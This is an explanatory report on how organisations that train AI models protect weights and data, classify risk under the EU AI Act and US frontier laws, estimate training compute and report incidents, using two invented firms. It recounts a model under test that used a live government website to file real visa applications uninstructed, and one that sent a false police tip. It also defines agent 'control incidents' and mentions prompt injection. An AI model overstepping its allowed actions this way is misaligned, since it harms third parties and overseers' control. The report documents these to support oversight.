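# Access controls, issue reporting and risk-level classification for organisations that train their own AI systems

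## What a developer has to protect, report and classify

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a file of numbers, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model does its task well enough. The organisation that trains the model, or substantially retrains one from elsewhere, is its developer and has three responsibilities that a customer mostly does not. It classifies the model's risk, controls which people and programs can access the numbers and the training data, and receives and handles reports of problems, passing some on to the authorities. Risk classification comes first because it determines how strict the access controls must be and which problems the developer has to report.

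This section uses two invented companies as examples. Firm A, a mid-sized business, downloads a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The model is open, meaning its maker has published the parameters for anyone to use. Firm A retrains it on old job applications and sells the result to employers in Europe and the United States as a tool for ranking applicants. Firm B is a laboratory that trains a frontier model from scratch. The US state laws define a frontier model as a general model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Firm B's engineers work with the model for months before any customer can.

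### What each stage leaves behind

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international panel of experts, divides the development of a general-purpose model into six overlapping stages. Different companies often handle different stages.

Developers first gather text, images or audio and clean the data, removing duplicates, private details and sometimes passages that contain dangerous knowledge. During pre-training, the model then works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it when it makes mistakes. Those strengths are the model weights, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer. Pre-training the largest models takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for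 any task. Developers then fine-tune the base model, using a smaller set of chosen examples or rewarding good answers, and alternate between tuning and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Firm A starts at the fine-tuning stage, with someone else's base model already on its servers.

A tuned model still needs other software, such as a chat window, filters and web access, and together they form an AI system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface. The difference matters legally because European law attaches some duties to models and others to systems. Developers can deploy a model to customers, through a website or as a downloadable file. They can also deploy it internally for their own staff, often before anyone outside the company has seen it. After deployment, developers collect feedback and fine-tune the model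 again, so new versions keep appearing.

Few developers publish the files that training produces. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes nearly everything, so its work gives an unusually full list of them. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. About 47 of those days went on base training, mostly on a first pass through 5.5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The team also ran two training runs side by side and merged the results, and in post-training they repeated each stage with different settings. Every such run produces another set of weights, so the final model is only one of many sets. The team released the training data, the 9-trillion-token pool that the main mix was drawn from, the code for preparing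 data, training and testing, the intermediate copies of the weights (checkpoints), the final weights and the training logs.

The Allen Institute publishes these, but Firm B would have to guard every one of them. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what leading laboratories were doing or considering, adds prompts, user feedback and written assessments of a model's unsafe capabilities, which a security team could easily overlook. A record of exactly how testers got a model to help with a weapon would be very useful to a malicious reader. Research know-how is even harder to list. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that it sits in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can give some of it away.

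| What there is to protect | At Firm A | At Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Old applications, with names, careers and hiring outcomes | Trillions of tokens, much of it public, some bought or written to order |
| Code | Fine-tuning scripts and the ranking product | Data, training and testing code that embodies years of research |
| Intermediate copies | A few files of about 16 gigabytes | Many files of a terabyte or more, some from before any safety training |
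| Final weights | The tuned ranking model | The frontier model |
| Logs and test results | Rankings of real people, error rates by group | Records of what AI agents did, results of dangerous-capability tests |
| Know-how | Little that competitors lack | Unpublished training methods |

Security planning nevertheless centres on the weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company because they are the product of everything the developer has spent on data, computing and research. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense, but needs the model's architecture (its internal layout), which he might infer from the weights, and enough computing to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens at the time. The weights of a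 model that ranked among the most capable of its day have already leaked at least once, and arguably twice. RAND cites press reports on leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and of one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

RAND also thought the weights were easier to defend than the rest, because a file of several terabytes is hard to move unnoticed and few people need to copy it. By contrast, an engineer can memorise an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources.

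Little of this applies to Firm A. At two bytes per parameter, its model takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. RAND observes that there is no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public, so Firm A need not worry about theft of the base model, though it may still need to guard against tampering. Its own tuned version deserves some protection, and the applicants' records deserve much more.

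### Why training differs from buying

A company that buys an AI tool does not hold the model's weights, so it has none to protect. Like everyone else outside the developer, it also sees little of what went wrong before the product reached it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public knowledge of how companies build and test advanced models as limited, especially for systems in internal use. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, noted that the AI Incident Database, with more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from deployed systems. It left out near-misses, which are events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not.

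Two recent episodes show that a developer may be the only party able to trace a failure to its model, and may still take two months to do so. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, told a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government. In the other episode, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the delay.

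Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, recommend that an organisation take on the risk-management work for which it has enough information and ability to act usefully, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. For most early failures, that organisation is the developer.

European law reaches a similar result through different rules. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the provider. According to the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* page, the provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An employer that uses Firm A's tool is only a deployer. Firm A also cannot avoid a provider's duties by pointing to the maker of the base model. The European Commission's *Article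 25* page summarises the rule that a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Firm A did this when it turned a general text model into a tool for judging job applicants. However, it does not take on the duties that apply to the underlying general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that happens only when the retraining uses more than one-third of the original training compute, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

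### Two meanings of "risk level"

People in this field use the phrase "risk level" for two different things, and a good deal of confusion follows.

One kind of classification rates the risk of a use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels. The highest covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. The next covers high-risk uses, such as AI components in robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts CVs. The other two are limited risk and minimal risk. The level depends on what the system is used for. The 8-billion-parameter model that Firm A started from would attract hardly any attention if it summarised meeting notes. When it ranks applicants, it can deprive a qualified person of a career, and the Commission points out that it is often impossible to find out why such a system made its decision.

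The other is the risk of a capability, meaning what a model could do in anyone's hands or on its own initiative. It might break into computer networks, escape its developer's control, or help a novice make a weapon. The UK government, writing about frontier models, called capabilities "the key driver of risk". EU law covers many of the same risks under the term "systemic risk", which includes loss of control over the model, according to the European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models.

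Neither scale can replace the other. A test for dangerous capabilities would not flag Firm A's ranking tool, even if the tool rejected every applicant over fifty. A list of sensitive uses would not cover Firm B's model while it has no customers, yet the UK government warned that merely developing a dangerous system can lead to harm if somebody steals it, if it leaks, or if it goes wrong during internal use. Both scales can also apply at once. An employer who used Firm B's model to rank applicants would be putting a model with systemic risk to a high-risk use.

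The classification then determines how strongly the developer protects its models and data. The UK government's guide proposes that a developer set risk thresholds in advance, tie specific safeguards to each, and be ready to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards exist. If Firm B's tests show that its model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, the model has reached a capability threshold in the firm's published frontier framework, and the firm must protect the weights more strongly. Firm A's classification does not change how it protects its weights, but it does affect who may read the applicants' files and who may change the ranking.

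Reporting duties are split the same way. As provider of a high-risk system, Firm A will have to tell European authorities about any "serious incident", broadly a malfunction that leads to one of a list of severe harms. Firm B has to tell American states about any "critical safety incident", a category that covers frontier models and will never apply to Firm A's product. Firm B also has European reporting duties for its model.

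The weights exist from the first day of training, but the tests that classify the model come later. RAND suggests applying strong protection by default to potentially risky models that have not yet been assessed. The UK government recommends assessing risk before training begins and setting trigger points deliberately low. These precautions cost money and slow researchers down, but they still look right for Firm B because it can relax its controls later but cannot reverse a leak of its weights.

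### The AI as target and as source

The word "incident" needs a similar distinction. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, separates cybersecurity incidents, which target a system or information, from control incidents, whose source is an AI agent that breaks its operator's limits without being instructed to. A spy copying Firm B's weights would be a cybersecurity incident. If Firm B's model exceeded its limits during a routine test and filed visa applications uninstructed, that would be a control incident.

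A single event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without anyone directing it to. But an agent that makes unauthorised payments may have caused a control incident without any hacking. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies count its actions as instructed and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. Attackers can also use AI as a tool. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) mentions its use to make phishing messages more convincing.

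The two types of incident need different responses. After a theft, the developer has to find out who got in and what they took, while after a control incident it has to stop its own agent and trace everything the agent touched, possibly on other people's systems. Firm A's most likely failure, a tool that marks down older applicants without anyone noticing, fits neither definition, because nobody has attacked the tool and it is still doing what Firm A built it to do, which is rank people. An incident process designed only for hackers and runaway agents would miss the harm it causes.

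### From promises to law

Most of these duties began as promises. In July 2023 leading companies made voluntary commitments to the US government on testing, weight security and vulnerability reporting. The UK government built on them in *Emerging processes*, a voluntary guide to nine processes published on 27 October 2023, days before its AI Safety Summit. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published safety policies at the government's request, according to a statement to the UK Parliament. At the Seoul summit in May 2024 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish frameworks with risk thresholds. Binding law followed when the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists February 2025 as the start date for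 the first bans and August 2025 for the duties on general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier-model laws. In July 2026 an amendment to the AI Act, the AI Omnibus, moved the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Firm B therefore already works under binding European rules, while Firm A has until December 2027 to prepare for most of its own.

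## Working out which rules apply

To find out which of these laws apply to it, a developer needs to know its legal role, where it offers or uses the model, how much computing the training uses, and how much money it makes. It should check this before training starts, because some duties begin at the planning stage. Firm A can do this in an afternoon, but Firm B is so close to one of the thresholds that the answer depends on how it counts.

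### Role and place

Firm A is already the provider of a high-risk system, its ranking tool. Whether it is also the provider of the model inside the tool is a separate question, and the main guidance is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A developer anywhere in the world can be a model's provider if it places the model on the EU market, which includes selling access online, offering a download or copying the model onto a customer's machines.

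The Commission also treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If Firm B's unreleased model helps run a service that the firm already sells in Europe, the firm can't safely assume that the law doesn't cover the model.

Firm A has to check the base model's licence. The maker of the base model is normally its provider. But if the maker has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU, and Firm A builds the model into a product that it sells there, the Commission regards Firm A as the model's provider, however little retraining it did.

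The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's frontier-AI law, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The definition does not depend on where the company has its offices or whether it has customers.

### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written FLOP. For most language models a developer can estimate it from two numbers:

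C = 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. It takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) to process the token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. If the developer trains on the same text several times, D counts every pass. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer ran 61 billion tokens through a model 164 times, so D was about 10 trillion.

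For the two firms the sums are:

- Firm A's base model: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23
- Firm A's fine-tuning: 6 × 8 billion × 2 billion = 9.6 × 10^19, or about 10^20
- Firm B's pre-training: 6 × 400 billion × 40 trillion = 9.6 × 10^25

The formula assumes a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those P should be the number used.

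The first method also works badly for reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training rewards the good ones. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts, including some that the developer discards. It is easier to use the Commission's second method, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Suppose Firm B pre-trained on 50,000 chips for 56 days, at 40% of a peak of 989 trillion operations a second (the Commission's figure for Nvidia's H100). That gives 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which matches the first calculation. By the same method, its later reinforcement learning used 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.06 × 10^26.

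The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%, so long as the provider documents its assumptions. For Firm B, that margin gives a range of 7.4 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. The margin hardly matters in Europe, where the firm is far above the threshold, but California's threshold of 10^26 falls within that range, and the state's law prescribes neither a method nor a margin. Firm B would be wise to log actual chip use and assume that California's law covers it.

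### Which training counts

The European Commission counts training computing in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it includes only computing that directly updates the parameters. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, it includes nearly all computing that made the model more capable before release: pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of private synthetic data. If the developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computing used to generate all 100 is included. If the developer merges the weights of several training runs, it adds together the computing used for each run.

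The Commission does not count computing used for safety tests or for failed experiments that produced only knowledge. It also excludes the computing used to train a "parent" model, a model whose outputs a developer uses to teach a smaller one. This exclusion could matter a good deal, because a small model with a very capable parent may be much stronger than its own computing total suggests.

California's rule counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", but does not mention synthetic data. Suppose Firm B had used only 3 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning, plus 2 × 10^24 on writing practice problems for it. The Commission's method would give a total of 1.01 × 10^26, just over California's 10^26 threshold. In California, however, a lawyer could defend leaving out the practice problems, which would bring the total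 to 9.9 × 10^25, and argue that the firm had no frontier model. New York and Illinois statutes use the same threshold, so a developer this close to it should check the counting rule in each state.

### The thresholds

| Threshold | What it triggers | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, images or video (EU) | Indication of a general-purpose model | The base model passes it, but its maker has the duties | Passes |
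| More than one-third of the original model's compute (EU) | A modifier becomes provider of the modified model | Uses 9.6 × 10^19; would need 2.4 × 10^23 | Not relevant, since it trained from scratch |
| More than 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Presumption of systemic risk | Far below | Passes about a tenth of the way through pre-training |
| More than 10^26 operations (state laws) | Frontier model | Far below | Passes only during reinforcement learning |
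| More than $500 million annual revenue (state laws) | Extra duties for a large frontier developer | Not relevant | Depends on the whole corporate group |

Firm A could repeat its fine-tuning 2,500 times before it reached the threshold of a third of the base model's compute. It may not know the base model's compute, though, because the Commission exempts makers of free, open-source models without systemic risk from documentation duties, and the maker may never have published its token count. If Firm A can't find or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^23 instead, about 3.3 × 10^22, which is still some 350 times what Firm A used. A modifier that reached the threshold would have to document only its own changes, but if the original model had systemic risk, it would take on the systemic-risk duties as well. The Commission says few modifications currently reach the threshold.

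The 10^23 test is only an indication. A model that can do nothing but transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP.

The law is stricter at 10^25. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Firm B learns this when it reserves the chips, so the notice may be due before training begins. Firm B may argue that its model is, exceptionally, less capable than the most advanced ones, but it must prove this, and citing its safeguards won't help. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as subject to the stricter rules if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

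California's definition also covers computing that a developer "intends to use". Firm B was therefore a frontier developer from the first day of training if it had already planned the reinforcement learning, and otherwise became one when it added that stage. The definition also seems to exclude a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, because it counts only the computing that the company itself has used or intends to use.

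A frontier developer's duties then depend on its revenue. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Those whose gross revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish a frontier framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to these large developers. Because affiliates' revenue is included, a small laboratory controlled by a large company counts as large. If Firm B has no affiliates and its gross revenue was $300 million in 2025 and $900 million in 2026, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2027.

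### Whether compute still works as a trigger

In December 2026 Anthropic gave lawmakers a reason to doubt the 10^26-operation threshold when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released data on how its models learn (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter replied that the largest Claude models may still have used more than 10^26.

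Under California's law, a model below the threshold is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Its developer does not have to publish a transparency report for it, and the California Legislature only "encouraged" developers to report critical safety incidents involving such models. McCandlish said the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside regulation. European law is less likely to miss capable models, because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can designate models below it.

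The problem gets worse as training becomes more efficient. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could train a model as capable and as dangerous as Firm B's with 3.5 × 10^25 operations after one year, well under California's threshold, and with 3.9 × 10^24 after three, under Europe's as well.

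Compute still has advantages that are hard to replace. The European Commission calls it an imperfect proxy but values it because it combines model size and quantity of data in a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. Its main advantage is that a developer knows it before training, when there is no model to test. But outsiders can't easily check it, because laboratories generally keep their totals secret. McCandlish said that people outside Anthropic had mostly overestimated the company's totals.

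Anthropic would lower the compute threshold and add a test of company size. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for models above 10^25 FLOP whose developers earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. McCandlish expects the change to bring in more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the investor David Sacks warned that a bill he said Anthropic had written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His objection would be strong against a 10^25 FLOP threshold alone, since training at that scale gets cheaper every year. It is much weaker if the company-size test stays in, because few start-ups spend a billion dollars on research.

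A company test also fits the way laboratories now spend. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, Firm B's pre-training run would cost about $134 million, less than 2% of that. The quarterly figure covers more than training, but a law based only on single runs can still miss most of what makes a laboratory powerful.

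Others want to measure the model instead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories compare pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. He meant it as a basis for shared limits on progress, but it could in principle also determine when legal rules apply. Loss reflects gains that compute does not. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025.

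But loss has serious faults as a legal threshold. OpenAI measured it on text from its own codebase, so rivals can't readily compare their scores. Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that takes Firm B past 10^26. Developers could also game it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that one could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would score very poorly on ordinary text.

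McCandlish wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run. Capability is closest to what the laws are meant to control, but nobody can test it until the model exists. The sensible approach is therefore to use a low compute threshold as a first filter, exempt small firms through a company-size test, and let regulators designate capable models that fall below the threshold. The EU already has the compute threshold and the power to designate models.

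California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to redefine "frontier model". It must consider how early and how easily a developer can tell that the law covers it, and whether others can verify the answer. Only the legislature can change the definition, so for now Firm B's obligations in California depend on the last tenth of its training.

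## Classifying a system by what it is used for

Firm A's main duties in Europe depend on what employers will do with its ranking tool, and its compute totals have little bearing on them. Firm A has to do the classification itself before the first sale. The AI Act has four risk levels and bans only the systems in the highest. Providers may sell high-risk systems if they meet a long list of requirements. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. For minimal-risk systems, the Act adds little beyond a general duty to support the AI literacy of staff.

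A provider can find the right level by working through six questions in order:

1. Does the Act ban the use?
2. Is the system a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under Annex I?
3. Does Annex III list the system's intended purpose?
4. If it does, does one of the exemptions in Article 6(3) apply?
5. Does the system profile people, which cancels any exemption?
6. Do any transparency duties apply?

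The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give the Commission's view on most of these questions. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. They were apparently still a draft in early December 2026. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Firm A can work from the draft but should recheck its answer when the final version appears.

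### Intended purpose

A system's classification depends largely on its "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use. The evidence for this purpose is the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The classification does not depend on whether anyone has used the system yet.

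According to the European Commission, writing "not for recruitment" in the terms of service is not enough to exclude that use if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. Any limit has to be concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

The point matters more to Firm B than to Firm A, which openly sells a recruitment tool. If Firm B marketed a general assistant in Europe as suitable for any office task, the assistant would be a high-risk system, because the draft treats a general system as intended for high-risk uses unless its materials consistently exclude them. If Firm B excluded hiring in its terms but published a customer story about a recruiter who screens CVs with the assistant, the exclusion would probably fail. This reading is strict, and laboratories have more reason to contest it than anything else in the draft.

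### Banned uses and regulated products

The European Commission counts nine banned practices, eight of which have been illegal since February 2025. The ninth ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), introduced it as two separate bans, so the total can also be counted as ten.

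A provider breaks the new ban if such output is the purpose of its system. It also breaks the ban if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. So if Firm B's model can make images, whether the firm can legally sell access to it depends partly on how good its filters are.

The ban that comes closest to applying to Firm A is the one on emotion recognition in the workplace. The Act uses that term only for systems that work from biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour. In the European Commission's examples, the way someone types is biometric data but the text they type is not. Firm A's tool processes only written applications, so the ban does not cover it. A feature that inferred candidates' emotions from their faces during video interviews would very probably be banned, and no safeguard could then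 make it lawful.

Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, including those covering toys, lifts, medical devices and gas appliances. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to check the product before sale (a third-party conformity assessment).

A component can count as a safety component even if nobody designed it for safety. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. A system that only adjusts the heating schedule to a household's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a higher bill.

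The July amendment wrote much of this reading into the Act. AI used solely for convenience, performance optimisation and similar purposes is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The wording may have left a gap, because the Act's definition of a safety component still mentions danger to property, while the new rule on dangerous failures mentions only health and safety. For example, a heating optimiser that cannot hurt anyone could still let the pipes freeze and burst. The May draft suggests that it is a safety component, but the amended Act could be read either way.

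The amendment also took machinery out of the main regime. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. None of this affects Firm A, whose software is not part of any regulated product.

### The high-risk list and its exemptions

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
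- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The list is exhaustive. A system that merely operates in one of these areas is not high-risk unless its purpose matches a listed use.

The employment entry covers AI intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's AI Act help site describes a tool almost identical to Firm A's. The example tool compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and gives recruiters a score or a "top 5". It is high-risk even though recruiters may overrule it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decision.

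Adding a human reviewer does not lower a system's risk class, because it does not change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the requirements for a high-risk system.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if its provider intends it to do one of four things:

- carry out a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews or detecting duplicate files
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, without changing the outcome
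- compare completed human decisions with past patterns, so that a person can review the discrepancies
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing or linking documents

A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions to be exempt, and the provider does not have to show separately that the system is harmless. But the European Commission reads all four narrowly, because it holds that an exempt system must not materially influence the decision. Ranking or scoring goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and merely labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" probably does too. Recommending a result in a particular case goes beyond preparing for an assessment.

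A provider also cannot split a ranking tool into a CV reader, a scorer and a sorter, and then claim an exemption for the harmless parts. The Commission looks at the combined system, and does the same for AI agents that work together.

The draft is inconsistent in places. For example, it presents a system that organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search as a narrow procedural task, but labels it with the letter of the exemption for preparatory tasks. This matters a little because a provider has to record which exemption it relies on. The Commission accepts that both exemptions can apply to a procedural task done before the assessment starts, so the safe course is to name both.

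A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Predicting how well people will do a job is profiling, but sorting them by age or height may not be. The rule applies even if the person profiled is not the applicant. For example, the European Commission describes a system that checks whether hiring decisions depart from an employer's usual pattern. Such a system could normally be exempt, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The rule leaves little room for exemptions in hiring, because almost any useful output about a candidate involves evaluating that person.

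### Firm A's result and its records

| Question | Firm A's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Banned use? | No | The tool reads written applications and uses no biometric data |
| Annex I product or safety component? | No | It is not part of a regulated product |
| Listed in Annex III? | Yes | It ranks job applicants |
| Exemption? | No | It evaluates applicants before any person has done so |
| Profiling? | Yes | It predicts job performance from personal data, so no exemption could apply anyway |
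| Transparency duties? | None extra | It produces a ranking and no written or visual content |

Firm A's tool is therefore a high-risk system under Article 6(2) and the employment entry of Annex III. If the firm later had the tool write a summary of each applicant, it would also have to check the rules on marking AI-generated text. The law firm Cobalt notes that the Commission has published guidelines on the transparency duties and that the EU's AI Office has developed a voluntary code on marking.

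The classification takes an hour or two, but the records take far longer. Firm A needs:

- technical documentation covering the tool's purpose, design, data and tests, with a plan for monitoring it after sale
- records of its risk management and quality management
- an account of the training, validation and test data, including checks for bias
- instructions for employers
- the logs that the system generates automatically, which it must keep for at least six months
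- a declaration that the tool conforms to the Act, and an entry in the EU's public database
- written agreements with the suppliers of its components

Firm A must keep the documentation for ten years after the tool goes on the market. If it is a small or medium-sized enterprise, or a "small mid-cap" just above that size, it can use a simplified form that the Commission must produce. The Commission must also publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, only three months before Firm A's duties begin.

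The supplier agreements are awkward for a firm that builds on an open model. The Act exempts suppliers of free, open-source components from the duty to make such agreements, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. Firm A downloaded its base model and may never have had contact with the maker. On a plain reading, it still must have a written agreement about the information and technical help it needs, and the European Union has now made breaches punishable by fines. The model's licence and published documentation may be the closest Firm A can get to such an agreement.

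To test the tool for bias against disabled applicants, Firm A may need health data, which EU privacy law protects especially strictly. The amended Act lets the firm use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The firm must disguise identities where it can, restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once it has corrected the bias. It must also record why it needed the data.

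If Firm A had been able to claim an exemption, it would have had much less paperwork. An exempt provider must still register the system and write an assessment before selling it. The assessment describes the system's intended purpose and explains why Annex III covers that purpose, which exemption applies, and why the system does not profile anyone. The authorities can ask for the assessment at any time. If they find that a provider misclassified its system to avoid the rules, they can fine the provider.

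South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also classifies AI by its use. Its "high-impact" category includes AI that judges people in hiring or lending, so Firm A's tool would very probably belong there too. A company can ask the Korean science ministry to confirm whether its system is high-impact, whereas in Europe a provider can consult a help desk or the authorities but remains responsible for the classification. The Korean government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

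### Changing one fact

Suppose Firm A sells the same model to job seekers instead of employers. An applicant uploads a CV, the model scores it against a list of vacancies, and only the applicant sees the scores. This tool is not high-risk because the European Commission puts tools that candidates control outside the recruitment entry in Annex III, even though they may affect who gets a job. The tool still profiles the applicant, but profiling only cancels exemptions, and a tool outside Annex III does not need one. Firm A would not have to register it.

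Other single changes have different results:

| Change to Firm A's tool | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters must review every ranking | High-risk | Review does not change the purpose |
| It only files CVs in a searchable database | Exempt, with assessment and registration | It does not evaluate anyone |
| It only audits past hiring, using anonymised records | Exempt, with assessment and registration | It looks for patterns in completed decisions |
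| The audit also evaluates individual recruiters | High-risk | It profiles the recruiters |
| It reads emotions from faces in video interviews | Very probably banned | Emotion recognition in the workplace |

A small product change can therefore move a system into a higher risk class without any retraining. If Firm A sold the CV database and an engineer added a "match score" beside each name, the database would lose its exemption with that release. The firm should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, a feature or its marketing.

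### The delay

The amendment delayed the start date for Annex III uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I products by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

The European Union's reason for the delay is that providers did not yet have the technical standards meant to show them how to comply, and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and systems for checking conformity. Starting on time would have raised costs by more than the EU thought justified. However, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, points out that the delay did not suspend the existing bans or the duties on general-purpose models, and that most transparency duties began on 2 August 2026 as planned.

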